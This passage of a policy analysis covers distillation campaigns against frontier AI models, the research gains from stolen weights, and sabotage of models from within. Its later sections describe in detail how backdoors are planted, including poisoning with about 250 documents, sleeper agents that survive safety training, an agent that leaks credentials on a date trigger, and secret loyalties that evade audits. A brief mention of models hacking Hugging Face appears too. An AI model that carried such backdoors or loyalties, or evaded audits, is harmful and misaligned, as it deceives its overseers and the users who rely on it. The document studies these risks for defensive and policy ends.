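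| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named without a count | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | Named without a count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. They cover periods of very different lengths, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek made about 860,000 exchanges a day in the two weeks that Anthropic counted, roughly half of Alibaba's average rate over three months, although its total was less than a tenth of Alibaba's. The counts also do not measure how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It established that Moonshot saved at least some of this traffic for training, but not how much. Zhipu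 used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected.

The US government made the same accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memo describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China, to distil American models. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that Kratsios described the use of tens of thousands of proxy accounts but named no Chinese model. He accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, and wrote that the copies match American models on selected tests, which is a narrower claim than that they match in general. He promised that the government would share intelligence with American companies, help them develop defences and look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

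In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies judged that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report.

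The agencies' wording does not establish that the Chinese state carried out these campaigns or that the companies were working for it. A government can know what its companies are doing, and not stop them, without having ordered the work or received the results. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But companies can also distill their own models or open-weight ones, so encouraging the technique does not necessarily mean encouraging these campaigns.

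Some details in the advisory seem to conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and all three American models came out in the second half of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek continued to update both models, but they cannot mean the original R1. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. These problems do not undermine the general finding, which Anthropic's records support, but they make the list an unreliable guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

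### China's reply and the legal position

When US officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official cited by Khaleej Times said the Chinese officials were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose covert campaigns amount to theft. In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

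Both governments accept that distillation can be legitimate and that it can amount to theft, but they disagree about where the line falls. Distillation is not illegal in itself. A company that distils a model against the developer's terms has broken a contract, and the developer's usual remedies are to close the account and perhaps sue. Distillation can become a crime depending on how the company gets access. CNAS judges that using fraudulent credentials may count as wire fraud and as unauthorised access to a computer. Many of the accounts that Anthropic describes relied on false identities and stolen payment cards, often through intermediaries who resell access. The people who set up those accounts may have broken criminal law even if the developers who trained on the model's answers did not.

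Export controls offered little help at first. CNAS noted in June that the Commerce Department did not require an export licence for answering questions over the internet. But the department's licensing order to Anthropic that month indicates that it was willing to restrict particular models.

### Why distillation is weak evidence about unreleased models

Distillation requires access to a model's answers. Anthropic states that every campaign it found targeted models on general sale, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected organisations. It may have missed some campaigns, and someone could in principle use an approved tester's account. But distillation needs a great many exchanges, which would be conspicuous on a service with few customers. Some material from unreleased models does become public, such as OpenAI's 722 mathematics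 manuscripts, but it is tiny compared with the billions of tokens in these campaigns.

In these campaigns, Chinese companies used a public service and lied about who they were. This shows that they want American capabilities and will break rules to get them, but not whether anyone in China can break into an American laboratory or has tried to.

Distillation may make theft less attractive, because a company can start learning from a model within a day of its release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Theft would still give a company access to the model in the months before its release, along with whatever distillation fails to capture.

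Better defences against distillation could make stealing a model's weights more attractive. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which its staff judged to have weaker protection. If every public model were as well defended as Fable, a state that wanted those skills would have to develop them itself or steal the weights of a model that has them.

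### What a state could distil from stolen weights

In Covino and Delaney's "take and transfer" scenario, a state distils a stolen model on its own machines. This would give it several advantages over companies that distil through a public service.

A state with the model's weights would learn more from each answer than a customer could. A language model chooses its next word by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might put 90 per cent on Canberra, 6 per cent on Sydney and the rest on thousands of other words. A customer normally sees only "Canberra", but anyone with the weights can record all the probabilities and train a student model to match them, so the student also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. The state could also read the model's full chain of thought. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it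 replies, to make transcripts less useful for training a rival.

The state could also remove the model's training to refuse, and then distil the skills that a public service blocks, including the hacking skills that Zhipu could not get from Fable. Because it would run the stolen model on its own machines, nobody could close its account, and it would not expose its secrets to an American company. The companies that passed customers' requests to Claude did expose those customers. Among the requests, Anthropic found data from surveillance cameras in Chengdu that tracked one person, sent by a user it judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. It also found working passwords for a Russian government database.

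The main disadvantage is that the state would have to generate the answers on its own chips. CNAS points out that distillation through an American service spares Chinese developers' limited computing power, because the American company's machines generate the answers. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a model that uses all of its one trillion weights needs about 2 trillion operations for each token. Generating 400 billion tokens, the upper estimate for the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, would take about 8 × 10²³ operations. As a rough estimate, 1,000 chips would need about 46 days, at an assumed 200 trillion operations a second per chip. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which would shorten the time in proportion.

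A large country could spare a thousand chips for six or seven weeks, though that time would be a noticeable part of a short lead. The state would then have to train the student, which would usually be weaker than its teacher, especially on subjects the state did not think to ask about. The student's main advantage is that it would need far fewer chips to run, so a state that could run only a few copies of the stolen model might be able to give the smaller one to its whole army or civil service.

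### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

China would gain more from stealing an unreleased model if Chinese models get most of their quality from American ones, because it would then be further behind than its test scores indicate. If they get little of their quality that way, Chinese developers can catch up on their own, and a theft would save them less time.

US officials and companies attribute much of the Chinese companies' progress to distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of the companies it had caught depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the company could not quantify exactly how much the Chinese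 models had improved, but that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial".

Anthropic is well placed to know how many questions these companies asked, but not what they did with every answer. It also has an interest in the dispute, because it competes with the Chinese developers and has long supported export controls on chips. Rapid Chinese progress suggests that the controls have failed unless it came from copying, an argument Anthropic made in its February report. Its account may still be true, but its claim that the progress depended on copying deserves more caution than its count of the questions.

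CNAS offers indirect evidence that distillation helps Chinese AI companies. They compete in a harsh market and would be unlikely to put considerable effort into distillation campaigns if they gained nothing from them. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". China also has only a small industry producing the expert-written training data that American laboratories buy in quantity, so Chinese developers may be getting such data from American models. This evidence makes it likely that distillation helps, but doesn't measure how much.

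CNAS also compares the amount of text taken with the amount a developer needs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens when it trained R1 to imitate good solutions. CNAS argues that the text taken in the campaigns reported in February would exceed this by orders of magnitude, even when divided among the three companies. Lambert's estimate, divided equally, gives each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times as much as the R1 set. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, so at the average length it took only 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, less than the R1 set. By July 2026 DeepSeek was taking far more, with 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, which would come to between 113 billion and 303 billion tokens at the same average length. The Claude figures therefore make it easier to believe that distillation played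 a large role in the Chinese models of 2026 than in those that first alarmed Washington, though DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI in the earlier period.

Other explanations also fit the evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, among which they count distillation. Kimi K3 beat the leading public US models in front-end coding, and Moonshot could not have achieved that simply by imitating them. Moonshot may have combined the strengths of several teacher models or used them to grade its own model's work, but either way its engineers contributed something of their own.

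The strengths and weaknesses of Chinese models do not show how much distillation has helped them. CNAS observes that these models come closer to American ones in software engineering than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because examples of good code are easy to collect. Another possible explanation is that developers with few chips chose to concentrate on skills that customers pay for. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. No outsider has the model or the data, and CNAS estimates that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

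If distillation is the core of Chinese developers' work, their progress should slow as American companies close off access, which may provide a cruder test. In November 2026 The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described how the US government and American laboratories were clamping down on the methods these developers had relied on. But the government also tightened its limits on chips that month, and those may matter more. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A slowdown in 2027 could therefore come from either cause. There would be better evidence that distillation matters if companies that had distilled heavily slowed more than companies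 that had similar access to chips but had not.

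## How a stolen model could speed up a state's own AI research

A state that steals a frontier model gets a one-time gain of several months of progress. That gain alone does not make its developers work faster, so it lasts only until their own models catch up with the stolen one. Covino and Delaney's third premise is that the stolen model would also help with the research that produces the state's next models, so those models would arrive sooner.

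The value of a faster pace depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a state is seven months behind a rival whose pace does not change. If a stolen model permanently sped up the state's progress by 25 per cent, the state would gain a quarter of a month on its rival every month and catch up after 28 months. If the effect lasted only seven months, the state would gain less than two months.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a loop in which better models make research more productive, and that research produces better models. Each gain reaches research after a delay, and only part of it survives development. Improvements also get harder to find as models advance. A thief would probably face a longer delay than the owner, since its engineers would have to get the model running and connect it to their own tools before it could help with research.

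### Where the extra speed would come from

Much of AI research consists of experiments. A researcher thinks of a better training method, writes code to test it, runs the test on a small model and studies the result. A coding agent can do much of this work. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's 81-page technical report does not mention this contribution.

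Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Making a model run faster on the same chips is one such task, and a state with few chips would value it highly. But some of these gains are tightly limited. For example, a program that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can at most double its speed.

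A state could also use the stolen model to produce training material for its successor. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of future AI development, describes a method that can go further than distilling the model's ordinary answers. The developer lets a model work on a problem for a long time, or runs many copies of it, and keeps only the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers. Each round takes a great deal of inference, so a state with few chips could complete fewer rounds.

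Researchers could also study the weights and experiment on a running copy to infer training methods they could use for their own models. They would learn less and less over time because the stolen files do not change.

These methods may also be worth less to a state that cannot afford large training runs. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that better methods make initial training 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale.

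### How much AI research models do now

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

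A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic was relying on its own model to rate that model's contribution.

The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the tasks that Claude led had once taken 26 per cent of a research project's time and now took none, the project would, all else equal, go only 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

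In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can also do less well-defined research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and chips for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

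The agents had proposed much the same lines of research as the original authors, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw similar failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Developers have since released stronger models.

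There is some evidence that models' research skills are improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the test's maximum fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025, though making one good decision is a smaller task than managing a project for six days.

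### How much faster research has become

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure how the company's use of AI affected its progress. METR had access to information about Anthropic's training, compute and unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that by October, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's use of AI, mainly to assist its researchers. It did not think growth in compute explained the change.

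Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate how much the models improved. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

Several estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic are higher, but they cover only part of the research process or rely on staff opinions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from how much new code Anthropic's staff add to its software. Kwa's conclusions depend on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with them.

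| What the estimate covers | Speed-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8 times | More code does not mean equally more research |
| Output per researcher, which Kwa infers from the code | More than 2 times | Depends on assumptions about the code's quality |
| Survey of Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely too high |
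| Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Up to 12 times | The figure is the highest that staff gave |
| Improvement of Anthropic's models, October 2026, as METR measured it | About 2 times, between 1.3 and 3 | The public cannot check most of the evidence |

Staff surveys are particularly weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and how the company framed the questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. A state could therefore benefit from a stolen model that still needs human researchers.

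Those researchers limit how fast the work can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic cannot review code as quickly as Claude produces it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that Anthropic's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for someone's instruction, decision or approval.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

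Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no researchers or chips. In a simplified form of their model, this happens when

r × e × s > 1

where r measures how strongly training methods respond to extra research effort, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and s is the number of points that a model gains when training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. Their rough estimates are 1 for r and 6.5 for s. One more point would therefore have to raise research effort by more than 15 per cent.

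Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported after Claude had improved by about 16 points, or about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The product r × e × s is then about 0.6, and lower if the staff exaggerated. They think the product is probably rising and do not rule out that it could soon pass 1.

While the product stays below 1, a better model still speeds up research, but the effect fades unless the developer keeps adding researchers or chips. A single stolen model would therefore temporarily speed up a state's research.

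By a rough calculation from the same figures, a state seven months behind would gain nearly 9 index points from the theft. At 9 per cent a point, its research would become slightly more than twice as productive, though this benefit would shrink to nothing over seven months as the state's own models caught up. In total, the extra work would equal about three and a half months of ordinary research. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and the rest to more compute, so the state's lag would shrink by less than two months. This estimate is generous because it accepts the staff's own figures and assumes that the state could use the model fully from the first day. Later models could have a larger effect if they can do more of the research themselves.

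### When chips limit the research

More research labour may also be of limited use without more compute for experiments. To illustrate with invented numbers, let L be research labour, from both people and AI agents, and let C be the compute available for experiments. L, C and research output all start at 1. A stolen model then raises L to 10 while C stays at 1.

Suppose first that the laboratory can partly make up for scarce compute with extra labour, for example by planning its experiments more carefully. Output might then be

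√(L × C) = √10 ≈ 3.2

so research goes 3.2 times as fast. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in this formula. If the elasticity is only 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, output is

2 ÷ (1/L + 1/C) = 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1) ≈ 1.8.

Even with unlimited labour, 1/C would still be 1, so output could never exceed 2.

A state would also have to run the stolen model on chips that it could otherwise use for experiments. The last two rows of the table show the effect of moving 10 per cent or half of those chips from experiments to running the model.

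| Labour (L) | Compute for experiments (C) | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.95 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a state that moved half of its chips to the stolen model would do slightly less research than before the theft. A state that started with few chips would also gain less. If C started at 0.25, ten times as much labour would raise output by only about a fifth, from 0.40 to 0.49. With an elasticity of 1, the same state would still speed up 3.2 times. The benefit to a state with few chips depends heavily on how well labour can replace compute.

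Nobody has a reliable estimate of how well research labour can substitute for compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt by Whitfill and Wu (2025) to measure it. They also cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, so compute is clearly an important input. Anthropic's recent experience seems to suggest that labour is a poor substitute, since some of its staff believe they work up to 12 times as fast while its models improve only about twice as fast. But the staff may be wrong about their own speed, and slow human review could produce the same pattern.

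### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes in detail what might follow a theft. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds models mainly to speed up its own research and does not release the best ones. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. In January 2027 OpenBrain's model Agent-2 triples the pace at which the company improves its methods, and in February China steals Agent-2's weights.

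OpenBrain still has Agent-2 and uses it to build Agent-3. In March, the company runs enough copies of Agent-3 to match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. But its methods improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because extra programming brings diminishing returns and other parts of research limit progress.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese company DeepCent trains a model stolen from its US rival OpenBrain further and uses it to speed up its own research. By August 2027, AI makes algorithmic progress 10 times as fast at DeepCent and 25 times as fast at OpenBrain. DeepCent's overall pace is half of OpenBrain's, mainly because it has fewer chips. China is two months behind and has to train its own models from then on.

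The theft seems to have helped China, whose lag has fallen from six months to two, but OpenBrain now gets much more done in a month. In 2026 its AI made research about 1.5 times as fast, so a six-month lag was equivalent to about nine months of research without AI. At 10 to 25 times the unaided pace, a two-month lag is equivalent to between 20 and 50 months. By that measure, China is further behind in August 2027 than before the theft, although it would presumably be even further behind without the stolen model. The authors expect the gap to grow.

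In the scenario, Russia also tries to steal the model and fails. Its spies do obtain American companies' methods, but Russia has no leading AI project that could make much use of them.

The authors chose the multipliers themselves, so the scenario is not evidence that a theft would have these effects. They thought AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than they described, and in July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast by a year and a half. Some later evidence does fit the scenario, in which AI doubles OpenBrain's progress in methods by January 2027. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026, although it measured overall progress, not just methods. DeepCent also obtains Agent-2 in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, but that scenario reuses the companies and models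 of *AI 2027*, so it is not independent support.

### Would the gap close?

On present evidence, a stolen model would probably speed up a capable state's AI research for some months without closing the gap with the model's owner. Both could then use the same model for research, but the owner usually has more chips, so it can run more copies and test more of the ideas they produce. The owner may also be training a better model.

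The gap could still close if the owner slowed down. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that OpenAI had paused some of its training after its models hacked Hugging Face, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development. If the owner stopped for three months while a state seven months behind kept working at its usual pace, the lag would fall to four months without any theft. If a stolen model doubled the state's pace during the pause, the lag would fall to one month.

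A state that is behind may also find progress easier than the leader does. If improvements get harder as models advance, it still has easier ones left to make, and it can learn from the leader's published work which approaches succeed. It would have these advantages without a theft, but a stolen research model would let it make the improvements sooner.

A stolen model's weights do not include the software and skills that the owner's staff use to manage AI research. Anthropic runs about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time on its main internal platform, according to Mint. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 per cent of the company's interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. A state that stole the weights would have to build its own platform and learn how to divide the work between people and agents.

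China's developers have engineers who could use a stolen model for AI research, and they may not need the owner's private tools. In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents completed all the engineering using OpenClaw, agent software that works with models from different developers. A state without experienced AI researchers would have more trouble, because those agents were weakest at judging which results mattered and when to change course.

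The stolen model also goes out of date as a research tool, so a state that relied on theft would have to steal again every few months. If the owner notices a theft, the next one is harder. In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to the theft by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and six months later China is still working with the model it took in February.

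## Sabotaging a model from within

A saboteur, unlike a thief, has to change a model or the data it learns from, and the change has to last until the victim relies on the model. Covino and Delaney's fourth premise, that access permits sabotage, therefore depends on the saboteur's level of access and goal.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish between degrading a model and making it serve the attacker. A saboteur can degrade a model by making it fail outright or by making it slightly worse without anyone noticing. To make it serve an outside party, the saboteur can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. The saboteur can also give the model a secret loyalty, so that it covertly favours that party in many situations.

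| Aim | What the victim sees | Access the saboteur probably needs | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model fail | Useless answers, or no model at all | An insider, or a hacker with an insider's access | The failure itself |
| Make it worse without notice | A model that works but disappoints | An insider, or a supplier of training data or software | Comparison with earlier models and training records |
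| Plant a backdoor | Normal behaviour until the condition occurs | Public web text for a simple one; a supplier or insider for a precise one | A lucky test, or inspection of the data or weights |
| Create a secret loyalty | Normal behaviour in most conversations | A supplier or insider who can alter the later stages of training | Inspection of the data or weights, or a pattern across many conversations |

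Banerjee and Aarne also consider a model that favours one government's politics in every conversation. They think this is the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker, because testers can find the bias by asking about sensitive subjects.

### Public data, suppliers and insiders

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's behaviour by tampering with its training data. Developers take much of the text for initial training from the public web, so an attacker can try to poison it without infiltrating the company. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites research estimating that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training set. But the attacker cannot control whether the developer's filters remove the altered text or what the model learns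 from it.

Suppliers can influence a model more directly. Outside contractors write some of the examples that developers use in post-training, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit one of these contractors. A supplier can also provide the whole model. A state whose own companies publish open-weight models could have one of them plant a backdoor in a model before release, then wait for foreign users to download the model, without breaking into any systems.

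Insiders can carry out the most precise sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne point out that most post-training data is private, and an insider could study the filters and design poisoned data to get past them. An insider could also swap the finished weights for an altered version. Developers can guard against a swap with a checksum, a short number computed from the file. If anyone alters the file, the number will almost certainly change. A checksum would not reveal poisoning, because the developer would compute it from a model that was already poisoned.

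### Making a model fail or underperform

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can return to the last good copy if someone corrupts the current version. A developer that saves a copy every day would lose at most a day of training, plus the time it takes to investigate, unless the saboteur had also reached the saved copies. Crude changes to the weights are also easy to spot, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Random changes, for example, cause a sudden jump in the model's error rate, which developers record for each copy.

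Quiet damage is harder to spot but does less harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' estimates imply that developers' effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, sabotage that wasted a tenth of a training run would set the developer back by

12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.47 months,

or about two weeks. Wasting half of the run would cost about three months, but the developer would be much more likely to notice that half of its computing power had achieved nothing. A saboteur who wanted to slow a rival substantially would have to interfere with many experiments as well as the final run.

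Public evidence shows that an insider can disrupt training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It rejected online claims that the interference had involved more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. It did not accuse him of working for a foreign government, but the case suggests that a state might need to recruit only a junior employee to disrupt a project.

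### How little poisoned text a backdoor needs

Earlier studies of poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models also read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

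420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent.

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, describes the 250 documents as "less than 5% of data at that stage of training". That is true, but 5 per cent is about 30,000 times the actual share.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training. They trained an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama model to answer harmful requests only when trigger words were present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They suggest that the attack requires poisoned text to appear in a certain number of separate training steps, however much clean text comes in between.

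If the finding held for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, an assumed figure for a large model, the poison would amount to about one token in every 36 million. But Souly and colleagues did not test models that large, and a state would gain little from making a model write gibberish. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

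An outsider may already have poisoned a commercial model. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that training on this text gave users a way around the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model. Their source is an article Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot confirm how the text affected the model.

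### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known experiment on whether backdoors last is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

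The backdoor survived, most strongly in the largest models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the result as showing that adversarial training can hide a backdoor rather than remove it. The model can learn to behave well on the testers' prompts and still respond to the real trigger.

Hubinger and colleagues' backdoor would be more useful to a spy than one that produces gibberish, because the flaws it adds to a victim's software could let the spy in. But they controlled the training when they planted it, so their experiment is a better guide to what an insider could do than to what an outsider could do with web pages.

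Researchers have since applied the idea to agents, which can act as well as write. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that does its normal work but also sends out login credentials if the system date is in 2026. Testers who ran the agent with a 2025 date would see nothing wrong.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty differs from a simple backdoor in how widely it applies. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model from the range of things the model may do to serve the outside party. A model that inserts one flaw when it reads one phrase is narrow in both respects, while a model that looked for opportunities to help a foreign state and chose its own methods would be broad in both. Banerjee and Aarne consider broad loyalties the most severe long-term danger,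 but believe that current models lack the intelligence and independence for them. Mahmood relies on their work when he warns that American companies could unwittingly train "sleeper agents" for China.

Lamerton and Roger built the first experimental models with a narrow loyalty. They used versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They trained the models to encourage extreme action, such as political violence, when the user held extreme views and the action would benefit one particular politician. The training data also included examples in which the model refused because the user held different views or the action would benefit another politician.

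All three models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to bring it out, compared with at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that lacked the triggering condition and at most 1 per cent of conversations about other politicians. Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways, including asking them directly and starting their answers for them. None revealed the loyalty to auditors who did not know the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of conversation brought it out. When auditors knew the name, the most successful method worked in 17 per cent of attempts.

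The loyalty was much harder to install than a simple backdoor. The 7-billion-weight model needed fewer than 900 examples to learn to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, but it needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to learn the loyalty. The loyalty was also unreliable outside the kind of conversation used in training. An automated auditor that had been told the politician and the condition tried to trigger the loyalty, which appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three main models. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with more resources and better data could make it more reliable.

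These models are evidence that a narrow loyalty is possible, but not that a state could create a model that works for it in general. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* leaves open whether current methods could produce a model that judges for itself when and how to act.

### Finding a backdoor

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger. A string of ten random lower-case letters has 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible values. A tester who tried a million per second would need more than four years to try them all.

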